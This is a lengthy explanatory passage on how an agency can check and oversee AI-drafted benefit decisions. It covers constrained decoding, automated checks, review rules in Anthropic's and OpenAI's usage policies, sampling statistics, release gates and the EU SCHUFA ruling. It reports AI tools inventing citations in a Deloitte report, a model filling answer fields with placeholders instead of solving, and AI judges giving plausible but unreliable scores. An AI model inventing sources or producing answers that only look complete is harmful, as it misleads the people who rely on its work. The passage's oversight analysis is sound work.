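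If the case goes to court, parents who know their score may want their lawyer to challenge it, which would reveal the score to a judge from whom the county had withheld it. If an agency has to choose, giving parents a chance to find an error seems more valuable than keeping the score from the judge, because a judge can hear arguments about what it means. But this is a judgement about fairness with little evidence behind it. The randomised trial in Larimer County tested the use of a screening tool, not whether families do better when they know their scores.

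## Do structured formats make errors easier to catch?

A caseworker can miss an error in an output even if she is the right person to review it and sees it at the right time. A structured output is meant to help by putting each figure in a field that she or a simple program can check.

### How software enforces a format

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To enforce a schema, engineers use *constrained decoding*, in which the software that runs the model rules out every token that could not continue a valid record. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 and picks the next token from those left, repeating these steps until the record is complete.

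Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token as

P / Z,

where P is the probability that the model originally gave the token and Z is the total for all the allowed tokens. If the allowed tokens had 80% of the probability between them, each becomes 1.25 times as likely as before.

For the applicant with the misread pay stub, the finished record might look like this:

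| Field | Entries the schema allows | The model's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "Within the income limit", "over the income limit" or "cannot be determined" | Over the income limit |
| Monthly income | A number, or blank | 3,900 |
| Pay period | "Weekly", "every two weeks", "monthly" or "cannot be determined" | Weekly |
| Evidence | Gross pay and the first and last dates it covers, copied from the document | $900, 1 June to 14 June |
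| Source | The number of a document in the applicant's file | Document 3 |
| Uncertainty | Anything missing or unclear, or "none" | None |

The record is wrong even though the schema allows all of these entries. Pay of $900 every two weeks comes to $1,950 a month, not $3,900. Enforcing the schema guarantees that the pay-period field contains one of four permitted entries, but not that the entry is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema".

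A record can be valid without containing a real answer. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) forced GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer maths problems in XML, a notation that labels each part of a text. The model's accuracy fell by about 59 percentage points. It put placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of calculating.

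### Leaving room for "cannot be determined"

A schema can also cause errors by leaving out the true answer. Suppose a pay stub shows an amount but no dates, and the model gives a probability of 50% to "cannot be determined", 30% to "weekly" and 20% to "every two weeks". If the schema doesn't include "cannot be determined", the software removes that option and doubles the other two probabilities. The model then outputs "weekly" 60% of the time and "every two weeks" 40% of the time, and the caseworker can't tell that it would otherwise have output "cannot be determined" half the time.

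The schema in the table has a similar gap because it has no entry for people who are paid twice a month. An applicant who earns $900 on the 1st and another $900 on the 15th makes $1,800 a month. If the model picks "every two weeks" as the nearest permitted entry, the office will record $1,950. Whoever writes the schema needs to know how people are paid, and an "other" entry would at least bring unusual cases to a caseworker's attention.

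Nguyen and colleagues prove that enforcement can't reduce a model's chance of giving the right answer if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the right answer. At each step towards the right answer, the software divides the probability of the correct token by Z, which is never more than 1, so that probability rises or stays the same. The guarantee doesn't hold when the schema excludes the right answer, as it does for the applicant paid twice a month.

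Offering a "cannot be determined" option doesn't ensure that the model will select it. The model that misread the two-week stub was given the dates and reported no uncertainty.

### Checks on the finished record

When an AI system's output is in fixed fields, ordinary software can check it without another language model. These checks give the same result every time.

| Check | What the software tests | An error it would miss |
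|---|---|---|
| Required source | Document 3 is in the applicant's file and contains the amount "$900" | The amount is right but the model misreads the period |
| Range | Monthly income is between $0 and $20,000 | A wrong figure that is plausible |
| Consistency | The dates fit the pay period | The model also copies the dates wrongly, so that they fit |
| Comparison with other records | Income roughly matches what employers reported to the state | Cash wages that no employer reported |

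The misread pay stub passes the source and range checks but fails the consistency check, because a 14-day pay period isn't weekly. It would probably fail the comparison too. If employers had reported $5,850 for the last quarter, the model's figure of $3,900 a month would add up to twice that amount over three months.

Required fields also make omissions easier to catch. If the schema requires an entry for every document in the file, a second pay stub that the agent couldn't open leaves a visible blank. This works only for omissions that the designer expected. If the schema has no field for a recent change in working hours, a record that omits the change still looks complete.

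The office has to decide whether to apply a limit while the model is writing or afterwards. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, limits on the answer itself helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone, with gains of up to 17.4%. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of eight names, and the software allowed only answers with exactly eight letters.

Enforcing a schema's limits while the model writes can prevent some mistakes but hide others. Suppose the model misplaces a decimal point and is about to enter a monthly income of $195,000. If the schema caps income at $20,000, the model has to enter a smaller number, perhaps $19,500, which is still wrong but passes the range check. If the office applies the limit afterwards instead, its software flags the $195,000. It therefore seems better to enforce the list of permitted pay periods during writing and check the size of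 the income afterwards.

Checks also raise false alarms. Wage records can be months old, so an applicant whose hours have just been cut would fail the comparison even if the model had read her pay stub perfectly. Someone has to look at each flag, and if most flags are false, caseworkers will start dismissing them by habit. (A record that passes every check may still be wrong, so passing isn't by itself a reason to skip review.)

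### Do strict formats make models less accurate?

A format that makes errors easier to catch may not be worth using if it also causes more of them. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, a common notation for labelled fields. The company dottxt, which develops constrained decoding software, replied that the comparison between free and restricted answers was unfair.

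Lee and colleagues tested whether models lose accuracy because they are asked to use a format or because software enforces it. They gave ten models problems in maths, science and logic. Across the six models with publicly available weights, accuracy averaged 61.5% when no format was requested, 57.3% when the prompt asked for one, and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not increase the number of correct answers.

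Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format, and they often did better on the logic puzzles. Their accuracy also held up when software enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy collapsed only in other formats, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON. None of the three was its maker's most capable model, so the results don't directly measure today's strongest systems, but they show that structured output doesn't inherently reduce accuracy.

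Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models in October 2026 and found that, with the same prompt and format, enforcing the format matched or improved accuracy. Their results were more favorable to enforcement than those of Lee and colleagues, probably partly because the two studies scored answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to give credit for right answers in a broken format, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it. Enforcement looks better under the second rule, which is also more realistic for an office whose software has to read the record.

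Letting the model reason freely before it fills in the form recovers most of the lost accuracy. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in ordinary prose and then convert the answer, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in only 2, though the models produced about twice as much text. The benefit can be large for very small models. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), writing a free draft first raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 15% to 39%, counting only answers that were both correct and valid.

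A model can also reason freely and then answer in a required format in one pass, with the format enforced only after a particular token appears. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that this produced a valid format every time and added only 5 to 20 tokens. But if enforcement started too early, it cut off the reasoning, and accuracy on maths problems dropped by more than 30%.

Dictating the reasoning itself is riskier. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but one model did 6.6% worse on competition maths.

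A benefits office that uses a recent model and JSON should lose little accuracy, especially since reading a pay stub takes less reasoning than these problems. The office should still let the model work through the file before it fills in the record.

### What radiologists did with three formats

If the model writes out its reasoning before it fills in the record, the office must decide whether to show that reasoning to the caseworker. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a model's answer to professionals.

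The researchers recruited 101 US radiologists who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans, typing in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 had no help from a language model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

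| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the control group | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges compare cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct with cases where it wasn't. Following the ranked list means giving its top diagnosis.

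Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The figures support this only in part, because the reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept right diagnoses. They rejected wrong ones about equally often whether or not they saw the reasoning.

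Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning also had more correct diagnoses to accept. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave a plain answer, and one extra correct case could raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points. When the researchers compared only cases in which all three formats were equally correct or equally wrong, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's help made the most difference. A separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for the model's correctness, still favoured the reasoning.

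The ranked list did little to help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an "illusion of completeness", so a doctor chooses among them and stops looking for others. Length can't explain the result, because the lists and the reasoning were both around 200 words.

However, the figures for wrong diagnoses come from few cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the ranked list, five with the plain answer and four with the reasoning, so the groups' figures come partly from different cases. Some radiologists would probably have made the same mistakes without seeing any list.

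GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues think a ranked list might suit a more accurate model. Radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so staff preference may be a poor guide for an office choosing a format.

The result is a reason for the benefits office to test whether seeing the model's reasoning helps its staff catch errors, but the office shouldn't assume that it will. In other experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. For checking an income figure, the two dates from the pay stub are probably more useful than a paragraph about how the model interpreted them. The office should also be wary of ranking possible reasons for a denial, since the true one may be missing.

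### Records that an auditor can use

A compliance-ready artifact also includes whatever someone would need to check the decision months later without asking the people involved. For the benefits office, that means a source for each finding, with a copy of the document as it stood on the day, and the version of the letter, the model, its instructions, the schema and the income limits then in force. The review gate already records the name, time and version, and the sign-off adds what the approver checked.

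Suppose an auditor asks in November why the office denied the claim in June. She opens document 3, sees that $900 covers 14 days, and finds the error in a minute. Because the record includes the model version, she can then search for every decision in which the same version entered "weekly" beside a 14-day period. If the office had kept only prose letters, she would have to read a sample and estimate how many other applicants lost benefits in the same way.

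Ordinary software should fill in the sources and versions, as it does for the approval record, because the language model could invent them. The artifact should also include failed checks and the reason for any override. Otherwise an auditor couldn't tell from the record that a check had failed.

A detailed sign-off is more useful than a signature. An auditor can't tell from "Approved by J. Smith" whether Smith compared the income with the pay stub. If Smith records each check, with entries such as "Compared the dates on document 3 with the pay period", the auditor can see which checks Smith reported. If an entry turns out to be false, the office knows which step failed.

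### The Deloitte report and the look of a finished document

A letter with the correct letterhead, legal citations and signature block may look as if somebody has already checked it. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte produced a document that could give the same impression for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had hired it to review the system that enforces conditions on jobseekers' welfare payments. Deloitte delivered a formal Statement of Assurance and, on 4 July, a final report with detailed footnotes and a list of references.

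Three days earlier, a department official had sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues". Nine were broken web links and three concerned page numbers. The list did not include the draft's most serious errors, which were footnotes citing nonexistent books and articles under the names of real academics. Checking for broken links would not have exposed an invented book cited without a link.

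A welfare academic noticed the false references, and the *Australian Financial Review* raised them with Deloitte and the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the final report. The newspaper later found that Deloitte had quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but the false citations came from a smaller formatting job at the end. Staff had given AI tools the list of sources and the draft footnotes, and asked the tools to complete the footnotes according to a style guide.

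In that letter, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October, its chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the firm agreed to a partial refund. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 and complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors.

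Structured checks would have caught some of these mistakes. Software could look up every title in a library catalogue and flag those it couldn't find. For the court case, it would also have to compare names, because the case number in the report was real but belonged to an unrelated migration dispute. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a source supports the claim, so someone would still have to read it. According to the newspaper's enquiry, Deloitte cited an article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify a point about software design, although the article criticises excessive conditions on welfare.

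After the errors became public, the department checked the footnotes and recorded the results in a table. Each row gave the page, the citation, a finding, notes and, where possible, a link to the source, so another person could repeat the check. But the only two findings were "Accurate" and "Review required", so a policy that the government had since updated received the same finding as an article described in the notes as nonexistent. An auditor who counted the findings without reading the notes would get a poor idea of how serious the problem was.

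The corrected report also shows why version records matter. On 26 September, Deloitte delivered new versions and wrote that the corrections didn't affect its findings. It had added the use of AI for code analysis to the report's methodology, but its list of changes included no disclosure of the AI that had completed the footnotes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the update as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026). There are now three versions of the final report, so anyone who cites it has to give the date.

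Similar errors have appeared in other Deloitte reports. Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025) describes fake studies attributed to real researchers in a health report for a Canadian province. Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026) reports that the government of Western Australia asked in October 2026 for a refund on a A$166,000 study of university mergers. Besides invented references, the *Guardian* found two costs that added up to A$659 million, although the study gave their total as A$399 million. Nobody has shown that AI caused the wrong total, but a spreadsheet that added the two figures would have flagged it.

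These cases are consistent with the concern that people accept a document more readily when it looks finished, but they don't prove it. The department may have missed the invented sources because nobody was assigned to check them, in which case it might have missed them in a rough draft too. The academic who knew the field wasn't fooled by the polished version.

Few experiments have directly tested whether polish makes errors harder to catch. A good test would give reviewers the same wrong content in a rough version and a polished one, then compare how often they catch the errors. Spitzer and colleagues came close, but when they varied the format, the content changed too.

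The benefits office could run this test by putting half of its planted errors in plain records and half in finished letters. Until it has a result, it can separate the record from the letter with little extra work. Supervisors would review the plain record, including its dates and failed checks, and the software would add the letterhead and signature block only after they approved it. They would still need to read the final wording, since a letter based on a correct record can still mislead, but they would already have judged the income figure without the letterhead around it.

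## Which outputs must be reviewed, and which can be released without it?

A supervisor who carefully checks every record will soon have a backlog, so the benefits office needs a rule for which outputs can be released without her review. It can sort them by how much harm a mistake would do, or by how often the model has been wrong. The companies that supply the models already sort some outputs by harm in their usage policies, which bind their customers.

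### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the company's current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026. The policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice to an individual who might rely on it, or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity.

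Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Each entry names particular acts. The employment entry includes changing a worker's shifts as well as hiring, and the education entry includes grading an exam that decides admission, unless it is multiple choice. Criminal justice isn't on the list because Anthropic bans its models from making or suggesting decisions there, with or without review. (It may agree different terms with some government customers.)

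The draft denial falls under public benefits. The policy doesn't require a second approver, so a caseworker could satisfy it alone by checking the draft against the file before making her own determination. But it sets no minimum time, list of evidence or error catch rate for a "meaningful" review, and measured catch rates vary greatly.

Several kinds of output need no review under the policy:

- general information that the model doesn't apply to an individual's circumstances, including wellness content
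- explanations of a decision that a qualified person has already given
- internal drafts, research, summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation
- carrying out a decision that a person has already made, or applying a fixed formula without any judgement by the model
- business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual.

The exclusion for internal drafting is reasonable, since few offices could formally review every set of notes, but it also leaves the most room for error. Suppose the model writes a case summary that wrongly gives the applicant's monthly income as $3,900, and the caseworker copies that figure into her determination. The policy arguably requires no review because the model recommended nothing, even though its mistake decided the case.

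The new rule is broader than the one it replaced. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that from 15 September 2025 the high-risk requirements applied only when outputs were consumer-facing, not between businesses. A company whose software ranked job applicants for another company's recruiters could have argued that no consumer saw the output. The 2026 requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. That seems a better rule, because a wrong denial does the same damage whether the model sends it to the applicant or to a caseworker who passes it on.

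*Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the duties themselves haven't changed and the new text only specifies when they apply. However, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that eleven named areas replaced seven broad categories, and that automatically generated content for publication is no longer on the list. A news site can now publish such articles without the human review that the 2025 policy required.

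### The exception for favourable decisions

Anthropic's policy also lets customers act on some recommendations without review if the result is "wholly favorable" to the individual and the law permits it. The exception covers paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions don't qualify.

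The exception could save the benefits office a lot of work. Suppose 700 of its 1,000 drafts are approvals, including 20 of the 50 wrong drafts. At five minutes per draft, reviewing only the 300 denials takes 25 hours, while reviewing everything takes 83. With a catch rate of 60% and no bypass, reviewers stop 18 of the 30 wrong denials and miss 12, the same as if they also reviewed the approvals. They might catch slightly more, because one in ten of the drafts they review is now wrong instead of one in twenty.

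The drawback is that all 20 wrong approvals go out instead of 8. These cost the state money, and they can also hurt applicants if the office later recovers overpayments the applicants have already spent.

The office also has to recognise which approvals are wholly favourable, and that is difficult because SNAP pays less as income rises. If the model mistakenly doubles the applicant's income and she still falls just under the limit, it will approve her for a smaller benefit than she is owed, and nothing in the draft will show that the amount is too low. A safer rule would be to skip review only when the draft grants the maximum benefit for a household of that size, because only an error in household size could then have reduced the payment.

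### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), published on 21 October and in effect from 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers decisions, transactions, form submissions and any other step that seriously affects someone's rights, safety, important interests or ability to get essential services.

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Usage policies* had banned automating high-stakes "decisions" but hadn't defined them. The change matters most for agents. An agent that closes a case because a form arrived late may not seem to be deciding anything, but the applicant still loses her benefits.

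OpenAI's list of areas overlaps heavily with Anthropic's, and also includes critical infrastructure, safety components of products and national security. OpenAI now introduces the list with "such as", so an action outside the listed areas can count too.

OpenAI also narrowed its 2025 clause on licensed advice, which now applies to building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others without a suitable professional involved. The clause covers a company that sells a chatbot for lease disputes, but not a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease.

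OpenAI's policy doesn't define human review or, outside licensed advice, require any qualification for the reviewer. It also has no exception for favourable decisions, although OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners. On a plain reading, the two policies would treat the benefits office's outputs like this:

| Output | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet explaining the income limit | No review | No review |
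| Case summary for a caseworker | No review | No review, unless software acts on it |
| Automatic approval at the full benefit | No review, if the law permits | Human review |
| Automatic approval at a reduced benefit | Review by a qualified person | Human review |
| Automatic denial | Review by a qualified person | Human review |
| Posting a letter that a caseworker has approved | No further review | No further review |

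An office that switches from one company's model to the other's might therefore have to add a gate for approvals. Because these are contract terms, they don't bind an office that runs another developer's model on its own computers, but statutory duties still apply.

Neither policy has a general exception for accurate models. If a model made one mistake in 10,000 denials, a person would still have to review every denial. Where the rules let the office decide whether to require review, as they do for case summaries, the office needs to know how often the model is wrong.

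### How many outputs to check

Suppose the office wants to stop reviewing case summaries if fewer than 5% contain an error. It picks some at random, reviews them carefully and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n random outputs are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate were 5%, 59 outputs would all be correct only 4.8% of the time. So if all 59 pass, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 correct outputs in a row.

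A good model can easily fail this test. If 2% of its summaries are wrong, which is well within the limit, there is only a 30% chance that all 59 are correct. To allow for this, the office could decide in advance to check 93 summaries and allow at most one error, which supports the same 5% limit. It can't check 59, find an error and then keep sampling until the error rate looks low enough, because that gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

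The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, a model with an error rate of 8.3% will appear to have a rate of 5%, so 59 clean reviews support a limit of about 8.3% rather than 5%. To support a 5% limit, the office would need 99 clean reviews. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, 59 clean reviews would support a limit of about 37%.

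Reviewing the sample more thoroughly is usually better than making it larger. The office can't phone every applicant's employer, but it could phone 59. At half an hour per case, that would take about 30 hours, compared with 75 hours for the quick review of 900 drafts in the earlier example. The calls might also reveal errors that no reader could find in the file.

The sample has to come from the outputs the office would release. If supervisors pick files that are easy to check, the result won't apply to the difficult ones.

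### Choosing a release threshold

An office that doesn't want to release a whole category of outputs without review could have a second model score each one, release those with high scores and send the rest to a person. But the office then has to choose the minimum score for release, and the scores may be wrong.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, published in November, use expert judgements to set this threshold. In their workflow, one model (the generator) writes an answer. Another (the verifier) scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, which the generator uses to revise the answer. The method has five steps:

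1. The organisation runs the workflow on pilot tasks. For each task, software picks one of several passing scores at random, and the generator keeps revising until an answer reaches that score or it runs out of attempts.
2. An expert marks each answer that passed as right or wrong. The pilot ends after a fixed number of these judgements.
3. A release rule combines a passing score with a maximum number of attempts. For each possible rule, software calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the organisation's limit.
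4. The software approves a rule only if that probability is very small. It sets a stricter standard than it would for a single test, because with many rules a bad one could pass by luck.
5. Of the approved rules, the software chooses the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If it approves none, people handle every task.

The probability in the third step is

P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B),

where R is the number of answers the rule released in the pilot, B is the number of those that were wrong, α is the error limit, and Bin(R, α) is the random number of errors that R answers would contain at that limit. When B is zero, this becomes (1 − α)ᴿ, the same calculation that gave 59 and 299.

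Cho and Sun prove that the selected rule's released-error rate is within the limit with at least the chosen level of confidence. The proof holds even if the verifier's scores are unreliable. Raising the passing score doesn't always lower the error rate, and allowing more attempts can let in worse answers.

The guarantee assumes that the generator, the verifier and their settings stay the same after the pilot. It also assumes that tasks are independent, that later tasks resemble the pilot tasks, and that the expert's judgement is the right standard. The guarantee doesn't cover errors the expert would miss.

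### What happened in the financial test

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about companies' financial reports. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, checked them in up to ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 53.6% in the first round to 88.65% in the tenth, so more than 11% of the answers would still have been wrong if every final answer had been released. Cho and Sun set the limit at 5% and the confidence level at 90%, and repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert judgements.

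| Release method | Share of answers released without review | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun, 1,000 judgements | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun, 3,000 judgements | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun, 5,000 judgements | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Score of at least 0.95 in five rounds running | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Perfect score in three rounds running | 1.30% | 0% |

The shares for Cho and Sun's method are averages. With 1,000 judgements, the software approved no rule in 27 of the 30 repetitions, so people handled everything. With 5,000, it nearly always chose the same rule, which released the first answer that got a perfect score within ten attempts. The extra judgements provided enough evidence to use the workflow but didn't improve it.

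The sampling was part of the reason so many judgements were necessary. Far more answers passed at the looser scores, so experts spent most of their effort on rules that turned out to be unsafe. Based on the release rates in the paper, only about one judgement in eight concerned a perfect score.

If each judgement takes as long as an ordinary review, the benefits office would recover the time spent on 5,000 judgements only after about 20,700 further tasks, or almost 21 months at 1,000 applications a month. The pilot adds less work if experts are judging answers they would have had to review anyway.

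No experts took part in the test. The judgements came from the benchmark's answers and a corrected automatic grader, with further checks by an AI tool and a researcher. Cho and Sun also removed 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine, but a real office would have to deal with such cases. The test therefore shows that the statistics work when the judgements are good, but not how good busy caseworkers' judgements would be.

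Harder tasks need more evidence. On a set of 1,676 difficult questions, the software approved no rule at the 5% limit, even with 800 judgements, although only 1.48% of the answers released under the strictest rule were wrong in the calibration data. The workflow may have been safe enough to use, but 800 judgements were too few to prove it. When the researchers raised the limit to 10%, the software approved a rule in 22 of the 30 repetitions and released 10.63% of answers on average.

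The number of judgements needed grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, the method needed 600 judgements when the true rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. Cho and Sun also prove that no method can avoid this relationship. An office whose model has an error rate just below the limit may therefore never collect enough judgements to show that the model meets it.

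### Observe, review or block

Statistics about past outputs don't show what to do when the software can't check a new one. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (October 2026), Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues treat missing evidence as a separate result. They work for Protom, an Italian consulting firm that uses the gate to decide whether a client's AI system is ready for use. The systems they assess look up documents before answering.

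The gate runs a set of test questions, and each check on an answer has one of three modes. A failed "observe" check appears in the report but doesn't change the decision. A failed "review" check sends the case to a person, and a failed "block" check stops the release. Some failures, such as a missing source or leaked personal data, always block the release, even if someone mistakenly set the check to "observe". The whole version is blocked if any test case is blocked.

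If the gate has no results for a case, it marks the case as "not evaluable" instead of giving it a default score. If an AI judge returns a score that isn't a valid number, the case goes to a person. Missing evidence is never grounds for the gate to approve a version.

This gate approves a version of a system, not each answer that the system later gives. The benefits office could still use the same three modes for individual records:

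| Check | Mode | If the check fails | If the check can't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter is under two pages | Observe | Note it | Note it |
| Income matches employers' records | Review | Send to a caseworker | Send to a caseworker |
| Source document is in the file | Block | Stop the letter | Stop the letter |

Designers tend to forget the last column. If the employers' database goes down, a carelessly written program might find no mismatches and release everything.

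Zeloni and colleagues also found that an AI judge can be unreliable without showing it. They asked two older OpenAI models to identify answers that the source documents didn't support. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, GPT-4.1 nano would rate the supported one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet its output was perfectly formatted and its explanations were plausible. GPT-4o scored 78% overall, but only 62% on legal contracts. Newer models would probably do better, but an office would still have to test its judge on its own kind of case. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 100 human-labelled examples before a judge can influence important decisions.

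Even a strict release gate makes mistakes when it has little data. In simulations where a new version was five percentage points worse than the old one, the stricter of two settings approved it 22% of the time with 200 test cases and 33% with 20. A simple comparison of pass rates approved it 29% of the time with 200 cases and 42% with 20. The stricter setting also held back between 24% and 49% of versions that were no worse than the old one, depending on the number of test cases.

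### When inputs or models change

A sample reflects the cases the office had at the time. Suppose the model misreads 30% of pay stubs from people paid twice a month and 1% of all others. If one applicant in ten is paid twice a month, the overall error rate is 3.9%, which meets a 5% limit. If a large local employer then switches to paying twice a month and that share of applicants doubles, the error rate rises to 6.8%, even though the model hasn't changed.

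The overall error rate was also misleading before the switch, because applicants paid twice a month already faced a 30% error rate. The office can find such a group only by sampling it separately, and each group needs its own sample of 59 outputs without an error to support a 5% limit. If that isn't practical for a small group, the office should keep reviewing that group's cases.

Model updates are a more abrupt problem. Cho and Sun's guarantee no longer holds once either model changes, and Zeloni and colleagues warn that suppliers sometimes change hosted models without notice. In their system, a new version of the judge cancels the earlier validation. The benefits office could tie its permission to skip review to one model version and one set of instructions, and resume human review of every output when either changes. That would be expensive if the supplier updates its model every two months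 and each new pilot takes three, because no pilot would finish before the next update.

The office should also keep checking some released outputs. Suppose its reviewers check 50 at random each month and catch 60% of errors on average, and the office investigates if they find three or more. If the true error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, there is about a 58% chance that the office will investigate in the first month. If the rate stays at 2%, the office will have a false alarm in about 2% of months. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for much longer.

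### Rare but severe errors

An error rate counts every mistake equally. Misspelling a street name and wrongly ending someone's benefits are each one error, so a model can stay within a 5% limit while making a few mistakes that cause severe harm.

Random samples are poor at finding rare mistakes. If one output in 10,000 contains a severe error, a random sample of 299 will contain no such errors about 97% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office would need to review about 30,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At 1,000 applications a month, that would take two and a half years, and the model would almost certainly have changed by then.

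Sorting outputs by harm is therefore more useful for severe errors than sorting them by measured reliability. The office can require a person to approve every denial and termination without first estimating how often the model gets them wrong. It can use its samples for outputs where an occasional mistake is tolerable and easy to reverse, such as tags on documents. Case summaries are harder to sort, because most mistakes in them are harmless but one wrong income figure can lead to a denial. The office could release the text of a summary without review but require the caseworker to check the income against the pay stub.

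## When does the law treat a person's review as real?

Suppose the caseworker signs the denial that the model drafted from the misread pay stub. If the office were in the EU and its staff followed the model's drafts in almost every case, a court could find that the draft itself was the decision, even though the decision is formally hers.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives refusing a social benefit as an example of a legal effect.

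An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person it affects has explicitly consented. Otherwise the decision is unlawful, even if the person never objects. The EU's data-protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, so adding a reviewer who approves everything doesn't exempt a decision from these conditions.

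Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. The agency told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. The score therefore played "a determining role" and was itself an automated decision, even though a bank formally made the choice. The Court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

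### What this means for outputs labelled as advice

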